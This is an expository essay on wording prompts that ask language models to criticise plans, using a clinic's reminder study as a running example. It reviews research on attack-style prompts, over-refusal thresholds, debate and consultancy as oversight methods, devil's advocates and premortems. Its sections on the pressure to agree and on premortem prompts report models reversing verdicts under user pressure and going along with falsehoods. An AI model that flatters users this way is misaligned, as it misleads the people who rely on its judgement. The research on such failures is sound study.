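In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 pieces of C and C++ code with known security weaknesses and 435 benign counterparts. They tested two prompts on the same code. One told the model to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines", which is close to an evaluation request. The other told it to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines", which is an attack request.

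On average, the "violations" wording raised the detection rate by 19.6 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 18.3. The table shows each model's results, including its detection rate when asked neutrally whether the code was safe or vulnerable.

| Model | Detection, neutral | Detection, "verify" | Detection, "violations" | Rise in detection from "verify" to "violations" (points) | Rise in false alarms from "verify" to "violations" (points) |
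|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 90.1% | 82.7% | 94.2% | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 75.5% | 92.4% | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7% | 91.2% | 96.7% | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 91.3% | 81.8% | 96.8% | 15.0 | 10.6 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 52.2% | 38.4% | 68.1% | 29.7 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.6% | 42.9% | 64.9% | 22.0 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39.3% | 45.1% | 75.5% | 30.4 | 30.4 |
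| Mistral Small 3 | 81.6% | 66.2% | 92.2% | 26.0 | 15.3 |

GPT 5.2 flagged 82.7% of the vulnerable code and 79.5% of the benign code when asked to verify it. When asked for violations, it flagged 94.2% and 93.3%. These rates give a *d'* of about 0.12 for the first request and 0.07 for the second, while *c* falls from about −0.9 to −1.5. The model already tended to object and could barely tell the two kinds of code apart, and asking for violations increased its tendency to object.

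The three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, detected more of the weaknesses when asked for violations, but their false alarms rose even faster.

Most of the difference came from the "violations" wording, which raised detection by an average of 16.1 points over the neutral prompt, while "verify" lowered it by 3.5. For Mistral, "violations" raised false alarms more than detection over the neutral prompt, although detection seems to have risen far more than false alarms when the two wordings are compared directly. With either wording, Mistral flagged more of the benign code than of the vulnerable code. LLaMA 3.3 was the only model for which "violations" added more detection than false alarms over the neutral prompt, and the advantage was just 1.2 points.

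Half of the samples were vulnerable, so a model that flagged code at random would have a precision of about 50%. With these two requests, precision stayed between roughly 45% and 53%. This limits the experiment, because results from models that can hardly do a task don't show how an attack request affects a capable critic, whose performance the wording might help or harm more. As Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge, the two prompts also set somewhat different tasks, since confirming that code follows a standard isn't the same as searching for breaches of it.

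The researchers also tested Java and Python, but that dataset contained only vulnerable code, so they could not measure false alarms. Claude's detection rate in Java rose from 52.5% with "verify" to 80.3% with "violations". The C and C++ results suggest that much of this gain would have come with extra false alarms, so it probably overstates how much the attack wording improved the model.

Asking for violations raised detection most for weaknesses that a model could find only by following the program's logic, by 11.2 points over the neutral prompt, compared with 4.2 points for weaknesses with a recognisable pattern. Models already caught about 91% of the second kind with the neutral prompt, which left little room for improvement. The clinic's flaw is probably more like the first kind, because nothing in the wording of a plan marks a comparison as unfair. A model is likely to be less certain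 about such flaws, so a small change in the prompt's wording can change its verdict without improving its reasoning.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A detection rate counts a flawed piece of work as caught whenever the model flags it, even if the model's objection is wrong. Shahriar and colleagues looked at the models' responses in cases where a change in the prompt had changed the verdict. All the models often named a plausible weakness that wasn't there and missed the real one.

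The detailed count comes from a related test in which the prompt described the code's author. GPT 5.2 called nine vulnerable samples safe in other conditions but flagged them when the prompt credited a distinguished security engineer. It identified the actual weakness in two of the nine, was partly right about another two and was clearly wrong about five. In one case, the program would crash if two attributes had the same name, but GPT 5.2 reported a memory problem that didn't exist. Nine cases from one model are a small sample, and Shahriar and colleagues give no such count for the "verify" and "violations" prompts. But the finding suggests that some of the extra detections were lucky. It also resembles the overcorrection that other researchers have found in code review.

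The format of the replies may have made this worse. The prompt required the models to begin with their verdict, writing nothing before it, and then explain it in at most ten words. The researchers acknowledge that the word limit may have constrained the models' reasoning. A model with space to trace the program's logic first might have found more of the real weaknesses or withdrawn more of its mistaken objections.

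This means a correct "yes, it's flawed" has limited value to someone using an attack request. If a model tells the manager that her sample is too small, she may recruit more volunteers and repeat the same mistake with greater confidence.

### Telling the model what is at stake

Another pair of prompts from the same experiment added a sentence about consequences before asking whether the code was safe or vulnerable. One said that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays from false alarms, and the other said that missing vulnerable code could lead to a security breach.

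The warning about a breach hardly changed detection compared with the neutral prompt, perhaps because models already associate security reviews with breaches. The sentence about false alarms lowered detection by 25.4 points on average. With that sentence in the prompt, GPT 5.2 flagged 69% of the vulnerable code and 67% of the benign code, down from 90% and 86% with the neutral prompt.

Adding "only raise real problems" to a request for criticism is therefore a risky way to filter out invented flaws. The models in this experiment responded to a similar hint by withholding correct objections about as often as mistaken ones.

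### More evidence that prompts move the threshold

Studies of quite different judgments have found similar results. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested how 13 models responded to safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, which are instructions that a developer places before a conversation. They counted a refusal as a flag, so a lower *c* meant a greater readiness to refuse. The average *c* was 0.55 with prompts that stressed direct answers and 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusal, and all 13 models had a lower *c* with the refusal prompts.

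Some prompts were vague, while others included a rule for doubtful cases, such as refusing when unsure. The threshold fell from 0.51 with the vague prompts to 0.36 with a rule. Sensitivity was 2.36 with the vague prompts and 2.41 with a rule, a difference chance could easily explain. Telling a critic "If in doubt, object" would probably have much the same effect.

There were exceptions. Prompts that stressed direct answers gave a *d'* of 2.46, compared with 2.25 for prompts that told the model to rely on the available evidence. These differences were small, and their direction varied between models. Refusing a request is also a different task from criticising a plan. In addition, the study tested each of its three most capable models on only 28 to 30 requests.

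In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked small open models whether German texts had a human or an AI author, and added a sentence stating the share of AI texts in the study. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should make any judge readier to answer "AI", but it doesn't make the texts easier to tell apart. The threshold for answering "AI" fell in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share, so its threshold had no room to move.

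Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and the change was statistically reliable in 28 of the 72 comparisons. In 14 comparisons, the answers varied enough to test both measures fairly. The threshold changed reliably in all 14, and sensitivity in three. Such prompts seem to mainly move the threshold, though sensitivity can change too.

Telling a model that most plans of this kind fail gives it a similar hint. A critic might reasonably take it into account, but it contains no information about this particular plan.

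*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to ordinary criticism. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations, which were either correct or broke one of the customer's requirements, such as staying within a budget. The prompt always included a customer review that revealed the error. The researchers varied the account of how carefully the recommender had checked its work. A detailed account made some of the models more suspicious, rather than too trusting as one might expect.

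Without an account, the models caught 99% of the errors and rejected 39% of the correct recommendations. With the most detailed account, they caught 100% and rejected 60%. Sensitivity rose from 2.42 to 2.68, while *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The effect varied a lot between models. A Qwen3 model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while those of two Claude Opus models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. The Qwen3 model reported almost the same confidence when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one, so asking how sure it was would hardly have helped to identify its false alarms.

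Chen and colleagues also calculated that, with equal numbers of correct and flawed recommendations, adding a detailed account was worthwhile only if a missed error was about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. The models had caught nearly every error without the account, so lowering their threshold for objecting could catch almost no more. The researchers varied the material under review and kept the instruction the same, so this is only indirect evidence about attack requests. It shows that a model can become more critical without getting better at telling correct recommendations from flawed ones, even on a task it does well.

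### What raises sensitivity

The choice of model seems to matter more than the wording of the prompt. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, differences between models had a far larger effect on *d'* than differences between prompts. Dong and colleagues asked 44 open models whether a tool would help in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room. Within a model family, larger models were generally better at telling helpful actions from unhelpful ones. Training a model on the correct answers also raised its sensitivity, but it moved the threshold too.

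The threshold also depended largely on the model. Most models were reluctant to say that an action was worthwhile, and nearly all of those tested on five rephrasings of the question stayed reluctant. Of two Mistral Small releases with the same number of parameters, one was reluctant and the other eager. A request to attack a position that gets a useful objection from one model may therefore leave another still too hesitant to object, or make a third object to everything.

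A preference for one answer word can also look like a threshold. Dong and colleagues also asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant using it was a good idea. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent reluctance came mostly from a preference for answering "no". Such a model might answer "no" both to "Is this plan sound?" and to "Is this plan flawed?".

Adding information can improve a model's judgment when changing the tone doesn't. When Laubrock put 16 correctly labelled examples before each text, sensitivity rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. Giving only two examples hardly helped. The examples showed the models which features went with which kind of author, which a stated percentage can't do. Some checklists of failure modes have also raised detection, perhaps for a similar reason.

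Chen and colleagues found a simpler improvement, which was to label each customer review with the name of the restaurant it described. In half of their tests, the prompt left this out, and models often rejected a correct recommendation because they couldn't match the evidence to it. Adding the labels cut false alarms under the most detailed account from 96% to 65% for the Qwen3 model, and from 58% to 30% for a Gemma model. Detection stayed at 94.7% or higher for every model in every condition, so the labels removed many mistaken objections with little loss of detection.

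In the clinic example, the manager would do the equivalent by telling the model how each patient came to get a text or a call. If she gives only the two percentages, the model has no information that distinguishes a flawed version of her study from a sound one, so its sensitivity to the difference is zero however she words the request.

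## The strongest case against a position

Once a model has the facts about the clinic's study, the manager can say, "Give me the strongest case against it." The *strongest case against* a position is the best one-sided argument that the position is mistaken, whether or not the model would endorse that argument.

The strongest case against a position differs from a balanced assessment, which sets out the considerations on both sides and how much each matters. A balanced assessment of the randomised study would be mostly favourable. The strongest case against it would rightly leave out the favourable part, because that is what the manager asked for.

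A *steelman* is the best version of a view one rejects. Suppose the clinic's receptionist opposes texts because she likes talking to patients. A steelman of her view might be that a call lets patients rebook on the spot. A steelman improves a view somebody holds, while the strongest case against a position can use any argument, including one nobody has made.

A model gives its own judgement when the user asks what is true or what to do. It could write a forceful case against the randomised study and then, in a new conversation, recommend switching to texts. Doing both would be no more inconsistent than a barrister arguing well for a client whose case she expects to lose.

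The argument for requesting a one-sided case runs roughly as follows:

1. If a position has serious weaknesses, the model can find them.
2. An instruction to argue against the position removes the pressure to agree with the user.
3. The user can tell which of the objections are any good.

If all of this is true, the user learns about weaknesses that the model would have left out of an evaluation. The evidence only partly supports each step.

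### Finding the objections

The models in Li and colleagues' study missed many of the planted errors even when told to check, so a model can't always find a serious weakness. It may also find some good objections but leave out better ones.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) provides some evidence of this from law. Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeal cases on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They told four models to "make the strongest argument you can" for one party or the other, while staying honest and faithful to the facts. For half of the arguments, they gave the models only the facts and the legal question, and for the other half they added a summary of the arguments from the real case.

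The researchers then had two of these models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, each argue against itself, and gave the summary to only one side. Across four models acting as judges, the side with the summary won between 56% and 68% of the time for GPT-4o and between 51% and 59% for GPT-5.1. Only one of the eight differences was statistically significant on its own, but all eight favored the side with the summary. It seems that the models, especially the weaker GPT-4o, had missed arguments that would have helped, so the "strongest case" a model writes may not be the strongest one available.

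### The pressure to agree

Asking a model for the case against a plan rules out praise, which removes one reason the model might leave out objections. But it can also push the model into making false objections, as a user's dislike did when Claude 2 commented on sunlight.

The pressure to agree can also return as soon as the user asks for a verdict. Suttle and Lillis had models decide the legal cases from the facts alone, then gave them GPT-5.1's argument for the party they had ruled against. They tested the argument both in a fresh prompt that didn't mention the earlier decision and as a user's reply following the earlier exchange.

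Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% or 18% of trials with the fresh prompt, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed it. When the argument came from the user in a continuing conversation, it changed its decision in 55% or 66%. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy. GPT-5.1 changed its decision more often with the fresh prompt (17% to 19% of trials) than in conversation (6% to 11%). Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in about 10% of trials in both settings.

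Suppose the manager gets the model's case against her plan and then asks, "So should I drop it?" Even though the model wrote the argument itself, its answer may still depend on which side she seems to be on by then. It would be safer to ask for the model's own judgement in a new conversation that includes the facts but not the one-sided case.

### Judging a one-sided case

Even trained readers struggle to judge how good a one-sided argument is. Suttle and Lillis showed two law graduates 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and asked which argument was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, when coin tosses would have produced agreement on about 90. Persuasiveness isn't the same as soundness, but the result gives little reason to be confident that a manager could tell a strong objection from one that only reads well.

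*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this with true and false claims. When people had little confidence in their initial view, models persuaded them equally well of truths and falsehoods. Falsehoods were less persuasive than truths only to people already confident in the truth. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

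How well a user can judge an objection probably depends on what she already knows. The manager knows how patients came to get texts, so she can reject a false claim that they chose whether to get them. But if she has never studied statistics, she may believe an objection that her sample is too small, whether or not it's true.

### Arguing against the truth

The most serious objection to asking for the strongest case against a position is that a capable advocate can also write one against a true position. Suttle and Lillis' four models produced 1,200 arguments, split equally between the two parties in every case. The fact that a model had argued for one party was therefore no evidence that the party should win.

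Those were hard cases, where one would expect good arguments on both sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue for plainly false statements about science and technology. They required each advocate to stick to a consistent line, because they feared that a model trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the true position while appearing to defend the false one. A model may therefore argue a false position less readily than a lawyer would, but the right instructions can largely make up for that.

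Here is an invented case against the sound version of the clinic's plan:

"The clinic followed each patient for a single appointment, so it can't know whether people will ignore texts once they get used to them. Patients can rebook during a call, but after a text they may put it off or never do it. The patients who most need a reminder may not have a mobile phone."

These points are all reasonable, but none gives the manager a reason to doubt that texts cut missed appointments in the study. A model could generate much the same points about the flawed version. The table shows which objections distinguish the two versions.

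| Objection | Flawed version (patients volunteered for texts) | Sound version (random assignment) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients chose their own reminder | True, and could explain the whole gap | False |
| The patients who got texts may have been better organised | Likely | Possible by chance, but chance can hardly explain so large a gap |
| A text doesn't let patients rebook on the spot | Worth considering | Worth considering |
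| Some patients have no mobile phone | Worth considering | Worth considering |
| Patients may come to ignore texts | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the objections about who got the texts apply differently to the two studies. The one about better-organised patients is the easiest to misjudge, because "may have been" is literally true of both versions. The manager can check an objection by asking whether it would matter just as much if the clinic had assigned the reminders at random. If it would, as with patients who have no mobile phone, it isn't a reason to distrust the comparison, though it may still be a good reason to keep calling some patients.

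### Asking for both cases

The user can also ask for the strongest case for the position and compare the two. If the model can write equally fluent cases for and against texts, fluency is little evidence that either is right. The manager can then look for points on one side that can't be answered from the other. In the sound version, the case for texts would mention random assignment, which answers the worry about organised patients, but in the flawed version it would have no such answer.

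Researchers have studied this kind of comparison since 2018, mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In a *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer the researchers assign, and the judge can question it. Consultancy is fairly close to asking a model for a one-sided case.

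Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used difficult questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The advocates, versions of GPT-4-Turbo, could read the story, but the judges couldn't. Advocates could quote from it, and a program marked quotations that matched the text as verified. The researchers limited every transcript to 900 words so that judges of debates didn't get more to read. They assigned consultants the wrong answer half the time.

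Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Language model judges did so 48%, 54% and 76% of the time, respectively.

Debate probably helped because an opponent could quote the passage an advocate had left out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which many of the mistakes people made under consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

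Khan and colleagues also made the advocates more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This raised the judge's accuracy in debates but lowered it in consultancies, because the extra persuasiveness helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. Someone who asks for the strongest case against a position and reads nothing else may therefore end up worse informed when the model is more persuasive.

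Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended this work to maths, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models as judges. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), they found a smaller advantage for debate over consultancy. Carro and colleagues add that when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate didn't consistently do better than asking the judge for the answer.

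The clinic is more like this last situation than like the hidden stories. The manager has given the model all the facts it has, and she probably knows a few more. She shouldn't expect a gain as large as the one from 60% to 88%.

### Newer results with human judges

Two more recent experiments used questions on which people already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), participants judged claims about COVID-19 before and after a debate or a consultancy. Carro and colleagues covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They collected 507 human judgments across their experiments and arranged for about half of their judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

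The table compares the judges' accuracy before and after they read the arguments. For the story questions, the "before" judges saw only the question and the two answers.

| Experiment | One side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, COVID-19 | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, science and technology | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

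Hearing both sides made judges more accurate in all three experiments, while hearing one side did so only with the hidden stories, where the judges knew nothing about the plot and could rely on verified quotations. In the other two experiments, hearing one side left accuracy about the same or slightly lower. But the judges in Carro and colleagues' debates started below chance, so they had more room to improve than the consultancy judges, and they were still wrong 42% of the time after the debates.

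These results may be too harsh on one-sided requests. The manager who made the plan already has a case for it, so a case against it might complete the pair. But the COVID-19 study suggests that this won't always work. People often resisted when the consultant disagreed with their initial beliefs, and when it agreed, their beliefs often became stronger whether or not they were right. A manager who is fond of her plan might likewise resist the case against it. A written case for the plan would at least make her set out her reasons next to the objections.

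*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also raises the concern that the comparison can make consultancy look artificially weak when researchers force a model to defend an answer it would reject. This is a fair defence of consultancy as a way of getting advice, but not of the attack request, which also forces the model to argue for a conclusion it might reject.

Comparing two opposing cases may help even if neither side answers the other. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier study that compared debate with several alternatives. The study found that the strongest alternative was "double consultancy", in which each answer had its own consultant. A user who requests two separate cases may therefore get part of the benefit of a debate.

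### When the better advocate wins

A comparison goes wrong if the judge rewards the better advocate instead of the better position. Suttle and Lillis measured this by giving 20 model configurations (some were the same model with more or less reasoning) one argument for each party. A different model had written each argument. Because the researchers assigned the writers to the parties at random, each writer should have won about half the time if skill made no difference. For a pair of writers, they calculated

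*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the number of times each writer won, and *n* is the number of trials. If one writer wins 75 trials out of 100, *p* is 0.25. It's zero if both win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins.

Averaged over all the pairs, the stronger writer won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest writer beat the weakest from 63% to over 90% of the time. Some of this influence may be legitimate, because a better argument can point out something the judge had overlooked. These cases have no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show whether stronger arguments led to better or worse decisions.

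The order of the arguments also affected the verdicts, although it has no legal significance. When the researchers swapped the parties, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 11% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 14% to 17% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16% to 18%. Random variation between runs doesn't fully explain these changes, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer at least 95% of the time when it had no arguments to read.

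A low value of *p* can also mean that a judge can't follow the arguments. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning seemed the hardest to sway, but it changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the order changed. When given only the argument for the side it had first rejected, it switched 82% of the time.

If one model writes both cases, the difference in skill mostly disappears, but a bias towards one side may remain. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* suggests that models might be more persuasive when arguing for positions they already favour. Two cases of equal length can also make a lopsided question look balanced. A manager who reads 200 words for the randomised study and 200 words against it might conclude that the evidence is mixed, even though the objections don't address the main finding.

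Giving both cases to another model to judge isn't a reliable solution. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop just missed statistical significance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tried having the two advocates work through their disagreement step by step until they reached a consensus. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges and lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. The conflict itself seems to have given the stronger judges useful information.

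It would be sensible for the clinic's manager to request each case in a separate conversation, with the same facts and word limit. If she then wants a model's verdict, she can ask for it twice, with the cases in opposite orders, and ignore it if the two verdicts differ. None of these experiments tested the whole procedure, but each part addresses a problem they found. A flaw that the model misses in both cases will still stay hidden.

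### Devil's advocates in groups

Groups used one-sided criticism long before language models existed. A *devil's advocate* is someone assigned to argue against the option the group prefers, whatever they privately think of it. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) reviews the research on human devil's advocates. Challenging the prevailing opinion can lead to better and more creative decisions. But people often struggle to argue for points they don't believe, which makes their objections superficial or unpersuasive, and their colleagues may come to dislike them for objecting.

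A real dissenter has the advantage of believing her objections. She can explain why she holds her view and will keep defending it after the meeting. A model asked for the strongest case against a plan doesn't risk becoming unpopular, as she does, but it is still playing a role rather than arguing from conviction.

Han and Martelaro also report that an experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2024) found that a model acting as devil's advocate could improve a group's predictions of risk under the right conditions. The best recent evidence on accuracy comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* by Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026). They asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Each person had different information that alone pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what they knew to find the best one.

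In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation and stepped in when it judged it would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage quiet members to speak, or argue for an alternative when the group agreed too quickly. It had no access to the candidates' ratings. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of the groups without a model.

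This is a substantial improvement, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from the devil's advocate, because the groups also got summaries and encouragement. The groups with a model were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Since a group counted as correct only if all three members made the right choice, some of the gain may come from helping people agree rather than from challenging their views.

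Participants rated their discussions and the effort involved about the same with or without the model. The researchers would have missed the improvement in accuracy if they had relied on those ratings.

Other experiments have measured satisfaction but not accuracy. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 12 groups of three "senior" members and one "junior". Each group held two discussions to make decisions such as whom to promote, and in one of them a model posted a counterargument after every eight messages. With the model, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Mental workload and how safe people felt to speak up didn't change significantly. The tasks had no correct answer, so the study couldn't test whether the groups also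 decided better.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with a similar design and 24 groups. The model's counterarguments again improved satisfaction, but across the whole experiment, about 80% of final decisions matched what the senior members preferred. The researchers also let the junior member send objections privately to the model, which posted them as its own. Junior members took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, so presenting their objections as the devil's advocate's ideas doesn't seem to have helped them.

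Han and Martelaro looked at whether criticism makes people reconsider their own work, which is closer to the manager's situation. They had 45 design students draft a website for reporting potholes and other problems to the city, then revise it. Between drafts, one group reflected unaided, another followed written steps for thinking about who might object, and a third dealt with objections from a model set up to be hostile.

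Students who used the model edited an average of 1.93 ideas, compared with 1.60 for those who used the written steps and 0.53 for those who reflected unaided. The first two groups also gave the same average rating, 5.47 out of 7, for how much they had reconsidered what makes a design effective, compared with 4.00 for the third. The model had no significant advantage over the written steps on either measure, so a good list of questions may provide much of the same benefit. However, the model's output included some concerns that neither of the other groups thought of.

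Students marked about half of the model's objections as useful and a quarter as not useful. The groups didn't differ significantly in how well students thought they had met the design goal, and the researchers didn't report an independent rating of whether the designs got better. More edits could mean that students fixed real problems or that they gave in to objections they should have rejected.

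Several students said they felt more confident because the model had criticized their ideas. That confidence is justified only if the model would have found any serious problem, and nobody in this experiment knew what it had missed.

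## Assuming failure and asking what breaks first

In a *premortem prompt*, the user tells the model that a plan has already failed and asks for the causes. This rules out the conclusion that the plan will work, which someone could still reach after reading the strongest case against it. The name comes from a technique for project teams, and much of the evidence for the technique comes from experiments on people, not on language models.

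### Three requests that sound alike

When asked "What could go wrong?", a model can reply that nothing serious is likely to. The prompt "It has failed. Why?" calls for causes whether or not failure is likely, so the clinic's manager can learn only from which causes the model names.

Asking "What breaks first?" also assumes a failure, and it requires a ranking without specifying what to rank by. If "first" means earliest, a good answer is out-of-date mobile numbers, because undelivered messages would show up in the first week. If it means weakest, the answer for the flawed version is the claim that texts halved missed appointments, because the patients who got texts had volunteered for them.

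The two rankings differ because bad reasoning may never cause a visible failure. In the flawed version, the rates of missed appointments (6% with texts and 12% with calls) average 9%. If texts work no better than calls, the clinic's rate will stay at about 9% after it moves everyone to texts. The messages will go out on time, and the manager will discover the mistake only if she compares the new rate with the 6% she expected. A model that ranks problems by how soon they appear could reasonably put this one last.

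A manager preparing for the launch should therefore ask what would go wrong first, while a manager who wants her reasoning checked should ask which claim has the weakest support. Either question will have an answer, even if the problem is minor. For example, the weakest part of the randomised study may still be strong enough to act on.

### Where the 30% figure comes from

*Performing a project premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a short exercise for a team that has just heard its project plan. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, whereas in an ordinary critiquing session the leader asks what *might* go wrong. Working alone, everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each, and the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

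Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly occurred than when they considered that it might. They didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones could have been wrong. Klein cites only this research, and he says they found that imagining an event has already occurred increases people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. Collins points out this mistake in *The premortem*.

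The comparison, as Collins describes it, also made the event certain and moved it into the past at the same time, so the 30% figure alone doesn't show which change mattered. If only certainty mattered, "This plan will fail. Why?" should bring out as many reasons as "It is next year, and the plan has failed."

### What the experiments on people measured

Klein later helped test his own technique in Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*. Across five conditions, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. The researchers credited both the assumption that failure was certain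 and the focus on reasons for it. The result is about confidence in the plan, not about whether the risks the students named were real.

A smaller experiment tested whether imagining failure has a different effect from imagining the future in general. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a plan for responding to a university security breach. Some imagined that it had completely failed, some imagined that it had completely succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure ended up significantly less confident than the control group. In a second experiment with 43 students, working in a group did not significantly change a premortem's effect on confidence. The researchers concluded that the technique led to better ideas, but they measured only confidence and understanding, and left the reasons and solutions themselves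 to future studies.

Lowering people's confidence helps only if they were overconfident. The manager should lose confidence in the flawed version of her study, but she would be wrong to abandon the randomised version because of a premortem.

Better evidence about the risks themselves comes from an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes. The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored the risks without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible.

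They were also better at naming the "black swans" that the people running the real project had missed. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a dissertation on the technique, uses that term for unprecedented, hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic risks. Comparing answers with what happened is a stronger test than asking a panel what sounds plausible. But 101 people make only about 20 teams, all of which worked on the same scenario, and one project's history includes only some of the things that could have gone wrong.

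*Problems with Premortems* (2021) found that premortems reduced overconfidence but led people to blame failures on causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. A manager doing her own premortem might likewise think of patients ignoring texts before she considers that she misread her figures.

People may also name a problem and then not fix it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams that listed an average of 17.8 reasons their game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent failure. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams scaled back their designs.

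### Why a model may respond differently

Premortems are supposed to help partly because they give everyone permission to say what they had been keeping to themselves. Collins retells one of Klein's examples, from a military project to write software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had been silent until then said the software wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would help, but they had been reluctant to mention it.

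A model has no colleagues to offend or career to protect, and it hasn't sat through the clinic's meetings. If the receptionist knows that hundreds of the mobile numbers on file are years out of date, a premortem with the staff might reveal this. A model can only guess at it, because its only information about the clinic is the manager's prompt. The manager would probably get more by asking the staff first and adding their answers to the prompt.

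A model tends to agree with the user, and a premortem prompt may redirect that tendency without weakening it. Once the user says that the plan has failed, agreeing with her means explaining the failure. Davide and Collovà found that a small model usually went along with a falsehood when the prompt presupposed it, and a premortem prompt presupposes that the plan has failed. The prompt may therefore bring out flaws the model would otherwise leave out, but it also encourages the model to make some up.

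People also notice how hard it is to think of reasons. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked students to list either three or twelve thoughts about success or failure, before an exam or just after they got their grades. The students' judgments depended on how easily the thoughts came to mind as well as on their content. Someone who struggles to think of a twelfth way to fail might take that as a sign that failure is less likely. A model can write the twelfth as smoothly as the first, so someone reading its list can't tell from the writing whether reasons were hard to find.

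### Models that check their own plans

Two studies had models look for failures in advance, but both measured the model's own later output rather than its criticism of someone else's plan.

In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had six models write step-by-step plans for 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen. A program carried out each plan and counted the failures. Some failures stop the plan at once, such as trying to pick up an egg with full hands. Others, which the researchers call *latent failures*, let it continue. For example, a robot that slices raw chicken and then chops salad on the same unwashed board can finish every step and serve a contaminated meal. The clinic's flaw is similar, because the texts would go out normally whether or not they worked better than calls.

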